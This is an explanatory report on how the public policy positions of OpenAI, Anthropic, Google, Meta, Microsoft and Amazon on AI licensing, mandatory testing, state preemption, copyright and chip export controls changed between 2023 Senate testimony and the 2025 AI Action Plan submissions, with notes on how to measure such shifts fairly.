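# How frontier AI companies' public policy positions shifted from 2023 to 2025, and how the shifts are measured

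## What counts as a policy position, and what changed in Washington between 2023 and 2025

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States the main ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google, with its research arm Google DeepMind; Meta, the owner of Facebook; Microsoft, a major partner of OpenAI; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Their executives testify before Congress, and their policy staff answer agencies' calls for comment, write to legislators about bills and draft public promises about how the companies will behave. Much of what the companies said in these statements changed between 2023 and 2025.

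Journalists and critics have described the change as a reversal, in which the labs first asked for regulation and then for freedom from it. The New York Times reported in March 2025, in *Emboldened by Trump, A.I. Companies Lobby for Fewer Rules*, that technology leaders had spent just over two years making the unusual request that Washington regulate them, and changed course once President Trump made AI dominance a priority. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, returned to the Senate that May, the reporter Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, saw a "notable shift in posture". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman in 2023, called the change an "about-face" in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* (Marcus, 2025). He also found Republicans in Congress far more resistant to AI regulation than they had been two years before. Because Washington changed at the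 same time as the companies did, it is hard to compare what a company wrote for one government with what it wrote for the next.

### Frame, position, commitment and conduct

"The companies changed their stance" can mean that they changed at least one of four things: their *frame*, the problem or goal around which they build their arguments; their *position*, what they say a government should do about a specific policy instrument (a government tool such as a licence, a mandatory test, an audit, liability or an export control); a *commitment*, a public promise about their own behaviour; or their *conduct*, what they actually do.

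A single sentence can contain both a frame and a position. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) quotes a 2025 filing to the White House in which Anthropic wrote that if there is evidence of critical national security risks from AI systems, developers should have to test for them. National security is the frame, and a mandatory test is the position. If Anthropic had argued for the same test by pointing to catastrophic accidents, only the frame would differ. Asking for a voluntary test instead, still on national security grounds, would be a softening, which is a change that makes a position or commitment less demanding in its scope, threshold, obligation or consequence.

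Researchers do not always separate frames from positions. Carvão and his co-authors sorted the 2025 filings into six "worldviews". One of these, "accelerationist", covers both an emphasis on competitiveness, which is a frame, and a wish for deregulation, which is a position. A company that began to talk about competition with China could therefore be classed as more accelerationist even if its policy requests stayed the same.

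Companies' conduct can differ from their commitments, most visibly in the case of the voluntary pledges on safety, security and trust that AI companies made to the Biden White House from July 2023. The pledges cover, among other things, external red-teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses, and bug bounties, which reward people who report flaws. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores signatories on what they did afterwards. IBM had hired another company to red-team its Granite models but had published nothing on how the testers worked, so it got no credit for that item. It also got none for bug bounties, because the scorers found no relevant evidence. Because the scores rest on public evidence, a company that keeps a promise without publicly documenting it gets the same score as one that breaks it.

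### The political calendar

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023 Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee, and the White House pledges followed that summer. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use" of AI. According to *Regulating AI* (2026), Biden directed federal agencies to oversee AI development through regulation, guidance to industry and international cooperation. Accounts differ on how burdensome this was. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* (2025) refers to "some light guardrails" on technology companies. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, told the May 2025 hearing that Biden had laid the groundwork for audits, risk assessments and regulatory certifications.

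Trump won the November 2024 election and revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). The order made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. Trump also told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that conflicted with the new policy.

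The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) (the AI Action Plan RFI) called for public comment on 6 February 2025. The Foundation's coordination office for computing research issued it on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and accepted responses until 15 March. On 24 April the government published 10,068 of them. Axios (2025) described the mood in the last days of the comment period as shifting from "a risk-averse approach" to "full-throttle acceleration".

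On 8 May Altman appeared before Cruz's committee with Microsoft's president and the heads of two firms that supply computing power. Also in the first half of the year, the administration backed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which Congress rejected. The moratorium was a form of preemption, in which a federal law overrides or blocks state laws on the same matter.

On 23 July 2025 the White House released "Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan". The law firm Skadden, in *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), described its focus as deregulation, permitting, procurement and export control. Fortune (2025) reported that 95 groups, including labour unions, parent groups and privacy advocates, had signed a resolution against an industry-driven AI policy the day before the release. In December Trump issued another order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework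 for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which renewed the effort to limit state regulation.

### What a fair comparison needs

To show that a company changed its position, an analyst needs a stated baseline and two texts of the same type from that company that answer similar questions. Most quick comparisons in the press lack at least one of these.

Measuring a shift requires comparing the same company's positions over time, but analysts often compare statements from "the industry" instead. Companies' positions differed in 2025. Carvão and colleagues read the filings of sixteen large technology firms and found advocacy for safety largely absent, with Anthropic as the notable exception. If an analyst quotes Altman for 2023 and Google for 2025, some of the difference between the quotations reflects differences between OpenAI and Google that already existed in 2023.

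The type of text matters because of genre effects, which are differences between texts that come from their type, their audience or the question their writers had to answer, rather than from a change of view. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) measured such an effect at OpenAI in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*. They searched for "ethics" and related words in 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 180 research publications that OpenAI staff had written or co-written, dating from December 2015 to July 2025. They found such words in 16 of the web articles (3.8%) and 31 of the publications (17.2%). Outside collaborators seem to account for some of the gap, since they co-wrote two of the three publications that used the word most. Length probably accounts for some of it too, because research papers are usually much longer than web posts and have more chances to contain any given word. Still,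 an analyst who compared a research paper from 2020 with a web post from 2025 could easily conclude that OpenAI had stopped using the word "ethics", when they had mostly measured the change of genre.

The same study shows why the baseline has to be explicit. On OpenAI's website Wilfley and colleagues counted 384 uses of "safe" and its variants in 2023, 687 in 2024 and 322 in 2025 up to July. At that pace 2025 would have ended at about 550. Measured from 2023 this is a rise, and measured from 2024 a fall. (These are raw counts, so they also grow whenever the company simply publishes more.)

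The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued two broad calls for comment on national AI policy, one under President Biden and one under President Trump. The first was *Request for Information; National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

| | 2023 request | 2025 request |
|---|---|---|
| Open for comment | 26 May to 7 July 2023 | 6 February to 15 March 2025 |
| Stated aim | A national strategy to "harness the benefits and mitigate the risks of AI" | Actions to enhance "AI dominance" and to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private innovation |
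| Form | 29 numbered questions | An open call for the "highest priority policy actions", with a list of about twenty topics |
| Oversight | Question 3 is about voluntary or mandatory oversight, including registration, certification and licensing | "Regulation and governance" and "technical and safety standards" are on the list, with no instrument named |
| Equity and civil rights | Five questions under a heading of their own | Not on the list |
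| Length limit | 10 pages, not counting references | 15 pages |

Respondents in 2023 thus had a direct invitation to discuss licences, whereas the 2025 notice said that Biden's order had "hampered the private sector's ability to innovate". Platformer observed at the time that officials had already made clear which kinds of action they would support. Even a company that had not changed its mind would therefore probably have talked less about licensing in 2025. But the science office allowed comments on any relevant AI policy topic and included risks in its own list, so companies could still propose rules, as Anthropic did when it asked for mandatory tests.

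The design of a consultation also affects who replies. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a comparison of public consultations on AI in three countries, found that the mix of respondents varied greatly with how each government publicised and designed its request. *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that individuals sent about 93% of the submissions to the 2025 American consultation, and that about 95% of these individual submissions concerned AI and copyright. The frontier labs sent only a handful of the 10,068 responses, so an average over all of them is almost useless for studying the labs.

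Few pairs of texts match on every condition. One of the better pairs for OpenAI is its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) and its filing of March 2025. OpenAI sent the first on 12 June 2023 to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the Commerce Department. According to a summary by Search Engine Journal, OpenAI suggested in the comment that registration and licensing might be necessary for future foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. Both filings are written comments to a federal body, but the agency had asked about accountability, while the White House in 2025 asked about dominance. Altman's two Senate appearances also match in speaker and kind of occasion, but in 2023 he appeared before a Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and in 2025 at a Commerce Committee hearing titled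 "Winning the AI Race". Such pairs are still worth comparing if the analyst says which condition fails and in which direction that biases the result.

### Silence is not opposition

When a topic is missing from a text, the company has not taken a position on it. According to Lima-Strong, Altman did take a position in May 2025, when he said that making developers vet their systems before release would be "disastrous". A codebook (the written rules a person or machine uses to sort text into categories) needs a separate code for filings that never mention vetting before release, because they are a different kind of evidence.

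IFP, a think tank, used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from the RFI responses. It used the 721 submissions from organisations, which were the most likely to contain substantive ideas, and tagged each recommendation with one or more of twenty topics. IFP reported that frontier developers wrote more than other kinds of organisation about infrastructure, deregulation and American engagement abroad, and described them as "avoiding" ethics, civil rights and the evidence of risks. "Avoiding" suggests a decision, but the tags only show that the developers made relatively few recommendations on these subjects. That may be because the science office had asked for top priorities in at most fifteen pages and had not asked about civil rights.

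That excuse does not apply to risks, which were on the list. Other respondents did address them, and IFP counted 605 recommendations on gathering evidence about them. Silence is therefore stronger evidence when the question invited the topic, and stronger still when the same company had raised it in an earlier text of the same kind. Even then, it is evidence only that the company stopped asking for something. Another text is needed to show that the company now wants the government to refuse it.

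### Why the measurement matters

Officials draw on what companies tell them. In California, a working group that advised the state on frontier AI policy received more than 60 responses to its draft, at least a quarter of them from industry, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Federal agencies that propose a rule must consider the comments they receive before making it final. It is harder to tell how much comments change the outcome. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 2,664 comments on 40 federal requests and proposals related to AI and found that, for comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. They found little support for the idea that comments alone let industry capture regulators by controlling their information. The influence of comments on the Action Plan is even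 harder to trace, because every respondent had to agree that the government could reuse its text without attribution.

A company may also take a public position partly to win officials' goodwill, in which case the position is poor evidence of what the company would ask for under another government. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)*, whose author tracks the labs' lobbying from public records, gives the impression that they are "even more anti-regulation in private than in public". By June 2026, some companies also had a reason not to ask for rules they wanted. Industry representatives who wanted clearer federal rules told Politico that they were afraid to press for them because the White House might respond with export controls on their models, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026).

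## Testimony and voluntary commitments in 2023

Accounts of the shift usually start with 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that governments would have to intervene to reduce the risks of increasingly powerful models. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large corporations ever coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them". The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that Altman's request was narrower than Durbin's remark suggests, and that he made it more strongly to some questioners than to others.

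### Altman's licence

In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) made three recommendations. First, companies working on the most powerful models should meet safety requirements, including internal and external testing before release and publication of the results. To ensure this, the government "should consider a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities", with incentives for full compliance. Second, a broad range of experts should write the standards and keep them up to date. Third, policymakers should work out how to apply licensing globally. Licensing is a much stronger instrument than registration, because a licensing authority can refuse permission, while registration only obliges a developer to tell the government about a model.

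He became more definite as the hearing went on. In his opening statement he said that the government "might consider" licensing and testing. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether tools like his should need a licence, he answered, "Yes. We've been calling for this." Senator John Kennedy then asked each witness what they would do if they were king or queen for a day. Altman said he would:

- form a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to take the licence away
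- set safety standards with specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, for example on whether it can copy itself and escape "into the wild"
- require audits by independent experts, in addition to checks by the company and the agency

None of his written recommendations had mentioned a new national agency. Four weeks later, in its comment to the Commerce Department's NTIA, OpenAI went back to cautious wording: licensing "may be necessary", in Search Engine Journal's summary. An analyst who takes the answer to Kennedy as OpenAI's baseline will therefore measure a larger shift by 2025 than one who starts from either written text. (Dates can mislead here too. OpenAI's web page gives 22 June as the date of the May testimony, which would put it after the NTIA comment of 12 June.)

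Altman never put a number on the threshold. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest way to set it would be by the computing power that goes into a model, though it would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred to define it by what a model can do and, pressed for examples, suggested the ability to manipulate a person's beliefs or behaviour, or to help create novel biological agents. Start-ups, researchers and open-source developers below the threshold would face lighter rules. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for the approach to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at every kind of mental work, and not for "what these models are capable of today". By that standard, OpenAI would apparently not have needed a licence for GPT-4, its best model at the time.

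Altman was less receptive to other proposals. He rejected the six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 that a widely signed open letter had proposed, and said audits and safety standards mattered more than a "calendar-clock pause". He did not claim that OpenAI had the legal immunity that internet platforms have for what their users post. But when Senator Josh Hawley proposed a new federal right to sue AI companies, Altman replied, "Can't people sue us?" He then agreed that clearer laws would be good.

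### Amodei's tests

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, appeared before the same subcommittee ten weeks later. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) asked for three things, but not for licensing. The most demanding was a "testing and auditing regime", under which new models should "have to pass a rigorous battery of safety tests" during training and before release. The tests would first cover misuse in biology, cyberattacks and radiological materials, and could also cover bias, privacy, child safety and a system's capacity to escape control. Amodei was not quite consistent about scope, since he described the regime as being for "new and more powerful models" but also wrote that legislation could mandate the tests "for all models".

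A rule that keeps a model off the market until it passes a test works much like a licence. Amodei told senators it was "basically prior restraint" (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-108*). Searching the labs' 2023 statements for the word "licence" turns up Altman's proposal but not Amodei's, which was at least as strict.

Amodei also wrote that rigorous standards might lead to "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this "may be a ...". Altman had warned that a new agency could slow American industry, to the benefit of China or another competitor. Amodei proposed to address that risk by securing the supply chain, including chip-making equipment, chips and trained models. He argued that if the United States kept these out of the wrong hands, it would have "breathing room" to be strict with its own companies. He also said those companies, including Anthropic, should have to meet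 stringent cybersecurity standards for storing their models, because the theft of a model has the same effect as exporting it.

Amodei also asked Congress to fund research on testing, because nobody could yet reliably find all the bad behaviour a model was capable of without first releasing it widely. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that specialises in measurement, oversee the regime. At the hearing he said he was "very agnostic" about whether Congress created a new agency or extended the powers of existing ones, provided that it acted fast. His target was 2025 or 2026, because he expected AI systems to be able to fill in the missing steps of a biological attack within two to three years. He also supported recalls of unsafe models and mandatory incident reporting.

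Amodei mentioned that he had signed a public statement on long-term risks with other companies' chief executives, but he argued mostly from national security and the need to keep America's lead. Altman also told senators that "U.S. leadership is critical". Both companies were therefore already using both arguments in 2023, so finding them in a 2025 filing is not by itself evidence of a change.

### The other companies

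The two chief executives agreed that some models should face a mandatory check before release, but not every company shared that view. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside Altman, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and she told Durbin that IBM had wanted such rules for years. When Graham asked whether the country needed an AI agency, she said, "I don't think so," though she later agreed with Senator Cory Booker that one could imagine the need for a nimble monitoring agency. IBM is not a frontier lab, but Durbin's remark about companies pleading for regulation applied to Montgomery as much as to Altman, even though they were asking for different things.

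Google rejected the idea of a new AI regulator in one of the roughly 1,447 comments that the NTIA (2023) received. As quoted in Reason's *Google Comes Out Against a 'Department of A.I.'*, the company favoured a "hub-and-spoke approach" in which a central agency such as NIST informs the regulators of each sector. OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI* reports that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, argued that this would suit the many different applications of AI. NIST has no regulatory powers, so a general-purpose model would probably be regulated only once someone used it in a sector such as medicine or banking. If Google opposed a federal AI licence in 2025, its position on licensing had not changed.

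Microsoft's position in 2023 was closer to OpenAI's, and it favoured licensing. On 12 September its president, Brad Smith, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the legislative framework drafted by Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal was "a strong and positive step towards effectively regulating Artificial Intelligence" (quoted in America's Newspapers' *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*). Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, had spoken in July of a national oversight body that would do "licensing and registration". Praising a framework commits a company to less than making its own proposal with a threshold, but Smith was responding to a specific plan.

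The sharpest disagreement was over open models. Meta defended releasing them, and had let outsiders download its LLaMA models and run them on their own machines. Amodei told the senators that the risks of the open models released so far were "relatively limited", but that larger ones were "going down a very dangerous path". He explained that a company can watch for misuse and cut off users when it runs a model on its own servers, but not once it hands the model over. Blumenthal and Hawley had already written to Meta about LLaMA, but Meta had no witness at either hearing to respond. A compulsory test before release would have affected Meta's approach most, since a company cannot withdraw a model that thousands of people have already copied.

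### The White House pledges

All of these labs nevertheless signed the same voluntary commitments on 21 July 2023. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the seven signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

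The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text of eight voluntary commitments. Outsiders can check some much more easily than others.

| Commitment | What the company promises | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Internal and external testing of major new models for weapons, cyber, self-replication and societal risks, among others | Whether a published report describes the tests; there is no minimum effort and no pass mark |
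| 2. Information sharing | To set up or join a forum for sharing safety standards and practices | Membership, but hardly what members share |
| 3. Security of model weights | To limit staff access to unreleased weights and run a programme against insider threats | Very little, since the measures are internal |
| 4. Reporting of flaws by outsiders | Bounties, contests or prizes for people who find weaknesses | Whether such a scheme exists and covers the model |
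| 5. Marking of AI content | Watermarks or provenance data for audio and images, and tools to detect them | Whether the marks and tools exist; there is no deadline, and text is left out |
| 6. Public reports | A report on each significant new model, with safety evaluations, limitations and effects on fairness | Whether the report appeared and has the listed contents |
| 7. Research on societal risks | To "prioritize" work on bias, privacy and the protection of children | Almost nothing, since there is no amount or baseline |
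| 8. AI for social challenges | To support work on problems such as climate change and cancer | Almost nothing, since most AI companies could point to some such project |

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The third commitment protects only "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so Meta could sign it and keep publishing the weights of finished models.

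The wording on red-teaming gives companies a lot of discretion. At the July hearing, Blumenthal contrasted Anthropic, which had worked for months with biosecurity specialists, with another company that he understood had used graduate students for the same task. Both could claim to have red-teamed their models. He concluded that "voluntary nonspecific commitments are insufficient". The text also does not require a company to hold back a model that does badly in the tests. Amodei had wanted legislation to make the tests mandatory and require models to pass them.

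Where the pledges mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2 among the examples of that frontier. This limit affects commitments 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6, which include all the ones that outsiders can most easily check. No model on the market in July 2023 was covered. It is unclear whether "current" refers to that month or to whenever a company releases its next model. Under the second reading, a company that always trails the leader slightly never has to publish a report. The list of named models suggests a fixed threshold, which almost any new flagship model would now exceed. An analyst who scores the companies has to choose one reading and state it.

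The companies set no end date. They "intend" to stand by their pledges until binding rules on "substantially the same issues" apply. Nothing in this sentence ties the pledges to President Biden's term or to his executive order, so Trump's revocation of the order did not end them. But "intend" is a weak verb, and the document has no penalty and no procedure for leaving. (Whether the companies kept their promises is a separate question.)

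The White House added in its introduction that managing AI's risks "will require new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement". The companies' part of the document was about their own conduct, so it is a mistake to count a signature as support for legislation. Google signed a month after its comment against a Department of AI became public, and the two were consistent.

### How firm the baseline is

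Some of the contrast with 2025 comes from simplified accounts of 2023. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), by a critic of AI licensing who had testified to Congress, describes the May 2023 hearing as full of proposals for new federal bureaucracies and "preemptive licensing and auditing schemes". This is a fair account of Altman's answer to Kennedy, but it does not fit IBM's testimony at the same hearing and omits the thresholds and exemptions in Altman's proposal.

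The conditions determined who would bear the burden of the rules, and when. Altman wanted licences for systems more capable than those of the day, and the White House pledges covered models more capable than GPT-4. Supporting such rules placed little burden on a company in 2023, because they would apply only to later models. A lab could in good faith favour a licence for a distant system and become less supportive as that system drew near. Amodei's case is somewhat different, because he asked for binding tests within two or three years and warned that they might slow his own company down.

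Critics suspected that licensing would also protect the companies already in the lead. When Senator Peter Welch asked about the dangers of a new agency, Gary Marcus named regulatory capture, in which an agency ends up serving the industry it oversees. He said the government might appear to act while imposing burdens that only big companies could carry, which would "keep out the little players". Blumenthal likewise warned that rules can help "the big guys to get bigger". Altman had raised the same problem just before Marcus, and his answer was the threshold, which would put the pressure on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies.

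That answer works for a start-up with a small model. It works less well for a challenger trying to catch up with OpenAI, which would need a licence just as its model became competitive and would have to meet standards that the leaders had probably helped to write. But a revocable licence and outside audits would also burden a leader. A company can want a rule both because it fears the technology and because the rule would hurt its rivals more, and it is impossible to separate the two motives from the transcript alone. Marcus, who was sitting next to Altman, told the senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was very apparent.

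Testimony has some strengths as evidence. Chief executives prepare it carefully, and the witnesses at the May hearing spoke under oath. Senators can also press for details that a company would leave out of a press release, as Ossoff did with the threshold. But much of what people remember from May 2023 is Altman agreeing with a senator who had put the proposal to him, and such an answer is weaker evidence of company policy than a paragraph the company's staff wrote.

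A hearing also does not show how hard a company will work for what it asks. Altman could call for an agency, and OpenAI's lobbyists could then work on something else. In the same year, AI companies were also lobbying over the European Union's AI Act, where legislators already had a text. Blumenthal said that industries often told Congress they were "all in favor of rules, but not those rules", and then turned out to dislike every rule. He thought the willingness of Altman and Montgomery was genuine. But his hearing was the first in a series meant to work out what the rules should be, and he did not yet have a draft for them to accept or reject.

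## Submissions to the AI Action Plan and testimony in 2025

Congress did not enact the licensing that Altman had proposed or the testing that Amodei had proposed. In February 2025 the Trump administration asked what its AI Action Plan should include. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all responded, and the submissions are the most detailed public record of what the labs wanted from the federal government that year.

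### OpenAI

OpenAI (2025) filed its submission on 13 March. Its first proposal was a partnership with the federal government that AI companies would join "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". The Commerce Department would run it, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute", the federal body that had tested advanced models under Biden. Members would keep officials informed about risks and new capabilities, and could test models on secure federal premises. In return the government would give them classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to contracts, protection for the information they shared, and relief from state laws.

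OpenAI justified that relief by pointing to 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced since January. It asked for "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security". Its one example was SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024. The scope of the protection is unclear, because OpenAI complained only about liability under state law, but the word "including" could allow broader protections.

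OpenAI wanted a federal law that would set aside the states' rules, but it did not propose federal duties to replace them. A developer that joined the partnership would have escaped state rules on frontier model security without any federal obligation to test its models. OpenAI wrote in a footnote to its filing that preemption "will require an act of Congress", so Fortune (2025), which compared four companies' requests two days after the deadline, was not quite right to report that OpenAI did not want federal legislation.

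The filing proposes no licence, registration scheme or independent audit for AI models, all of which Altman had supported in 2023. It says that developers should follow "clear, common-sense technical standards" and be "held accountable when they don't", but doesn't specify who would hold them accountable or how.

OpenAI proposed loosening the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers with different access to advanced American chips. It wanted to keep the tiers but move many countries into the top one, leaving in the middle tier only those with a history of letting controlled chips reach China and its allies. It also wanted to remove the caps on how much computing power a country could buy. Under the proposal, China would remain shut out, possibly with controls on more types of chip, and the United States would coordinate a global ban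 on chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

OpenAI also cited competition with China in asking the government to protect AI training as fair use, the American doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted works without the owner's permission. If Chinese developers could use all the data they wanted and American ones could not, it wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". Its example of the threat was DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had released R1, a strong and freely available model, that January. Platformer noted that both OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had lobbied for before DeepSeek was widely known.

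The longest list of requests concerned infrastructure. OpenAI supported tax credits, loans and federal guarantees to buy computing power, and proposed a "National Transmission Highway Act" to speed up power lines and gas pipelines. It also wanted exemptions from environmental review, and priority for data centres when turbines and transformers were scarce. In the same chapter, OpenAI proposed that the government require AI companies to give public universities "meaningful amounts of compute".

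### Anthropic

Anthropic (2025) had filed a week earlier, on 6 March. It asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, which, according to Fortune, the administration's mass firings had hit hard. It also proposed that NIST work with developers and the intelligence agencies on tests for national security risks, and that the government hire specialists and get the classified computers needed to run the tests.

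Anthropic's 2025 filing supported compulsory testing only conditionally. Anthropic wrote that developers "should be required" to test for critical national security risks if there is evidence that AI systems pose them, but that the government must first be able to gather and weigh that evidence. In 2023 Amodei had wanted tests that models would have to pass before release, in place by 2025 or 2026. The 2025 filing has no date and no requirement to pass, and it covers only national security. Anthropic was therefore asking for a weaker and narrower requirement than in 2023, though it still asked for more than OpenAI did.

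Anthropic also did not say how much evidence would trigger the requirement. Elsewhere in the filing, it reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements" in its capacity to support aspects of biological weapons development, and a reader could take this as enough. The audience may explain part of the difference from 2023, when Amodei was addressing senators, who can write a mandate into law. The 2025 filing went to the White House science office, which cannot, but OpenAI and Google both used their filings to ask for changes that only Congress could make.

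Anthropic's request on security changed similarly. Amodei had told senators that AI companies should have to meet stringent cybersecurity standards. In 2025 the company asked NIST to develop such standards and wanted the government to encourage their use through "meaningful incentives" in procurement. It also asked for faster security clearances and for channels that labs and intelligence agencies could use to share warnings. Any firmer requirements, for highly autonomous models, would wait for a study.

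Anthropic was strictest about chips. It wanted the government to:

- stop sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls
- require countries at high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with Washington before they could host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips
- lower the number of H100 chips, then 1,700 or about $40 million worth, that a buyer in a middle-tier country could order without review
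- give the Commerce Department's export control bureau more money for enforcement

These rules would mainly burden chip makers and their foreign customers. The rules are consistent with Amodei's 2023 argument for securing the supply chain, which he made alongside a call for strict domestic rules. In 2025 Anthropic still asked for strict chip controls, but its request for domestic rules was weaker.

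The company also set a target of 50 extra gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027. It expected that training a single frontier model would need about five gigawatts by then. It proposed that the government find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to it. It also wanted official surveys to track how AI was changing work, and a study of how AI might affect the tax base.

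Anthropic's ten-page submission did not mention preemption, liability or copyright, although the limit was fifteen pages and the science office had listed intellectual property as a topic. But Anthropic belonged to AI Progress, a coalition that also included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and that made its own submission on 14 March. AI Progress (2025) asked policymakers to affirm that training on publicly available works is fair use, and to resist federal and state legislation that would impose "undue regulatory burdens on AI developers". It also opposed laws that would require developers to disclose their training data.

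Anthropic's membership in the coalition does not prove that it agreed with every sentence, and the coalition did not ask for preemption. But an analyst who coded only Anthropic's own filing would record that the company said nothing about copyright, even though its coalition had sent the same office six pages on the subject.

### Google

Like OpenAI, Google (2025) asked the administration, in its submission of 13 March, to support federal legislation preempting state laws that affect frontier models. A "unified national framework" focused on national security would replace them. Google did not offer to join anything in exchange. It also wanted a national approach to privacy, again to avoid differences between states.

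Testing would have been voluntary under the national framework. Google suggested that the Commerce Department and NIST create "voluntary technical evaluations for major AI risks" and help build a private industry of evaluators. It wanted regulation to focus on particular applications and build on each sector's existing rules, an approach that closely resembles the "hub-and-spoke" model it had recommended in 2023, when it opposed a Department of AI. In a passage about foreign rules, Google added that governments "should generally not impose regulatory checkpoints on the development of underlying AI models". A licence to develop a model is such a checkpoint, although Google did not use the word "licence". Its position on licensing appears not to have changed since 2023.

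Google went into more detail than OpenAI on liability. It wrote that where a government creates legal duties for high-risk systems, whoever has the most control over a step should be responsible for that step, and developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". Platformer took this to mean that Google did not want to be responsible if someone used a future version of its Gemini model to create a new pathogen. The wording supports that reading, although under this principle a developer would still be responsible for the steps it controls. Google also opposed any disclosure rule that would reveal trade secrets or help people get around a model's protections.

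Google, itself a cloud provider, was the most critical of the diffusion rule, which it said put "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". But it shared the rule's security goals and, like Anthropic, wanted the export control bureau to have enough resources. It also defended fair use and exceptions for text and data mining in its comments on training data, and asked for privacy laws that exempt publicly available information.

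A later paper, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, suggests a "frontier AI regulatory organization" that could be modeled on industry-funded bodies under federal oversight, such as the one that polices American stockbrokers. The suggested organization is closer to a regulator than anything in the 2025 filing.

### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the question of xAI

Most of Meta's submission concerned open models. According to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI Action Plan*, Meta urged the government not to restrict these models and to use them wherever possible in federal agencies. It argued that export controls on open models would let Chinese companies such as DeepSeek win the AI race. Platformer pointed out that Meta did not mention that researchers had been caught using its Llama model to build applications for the Chinese military.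 Meta also wanted the president to declare by executive order that training on public data is fair use, and it warned that differing state rules would raise costs.

In *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, Rishi Dinesh, a student at Georgetown University, compared seven companies' submissions with the finished plan. He found two of Meta's requests almost intact in the plan, one for a nationwide permit for data centres and one for faster permits under the Clean Water Act. He argued that coincidence cannot explain such similarities, partly because agencies must consider the comments they receive. But that legal duty applies when an agency makes a rule, and the Action Plan was not a rule. The detail of the permit request is better evidence that someone in the White House had read Meta's text. Dinesh also credited Meta with the plan's support for open models because, he said, no other leading AI company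 had discussed them. OpenAI had discussed them, however, calling the choice between open and closed models a false one and writing that "we need both".

Microsoft concentrated on electricity, data centre permits, worker training and access to publicly funded data. It supported new laws against deepfake fraud. Dinesh reports that it preferred voluntary, industry-led standards. Its president had praised a Senate framework that included licensing in September 2023, but no such plan was under consideration in March 2025. PYMNTS does not list open-weight models among Microsoft's main requests of 2025, but the company published a letter supporting them in August 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

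Amazon asked for nuclear power, new transmission lines and greater use of cloud services by federal agencies. It explicitly asked for federal preemption, and it also wanted federal support for the science of evaluating models for national security risks.

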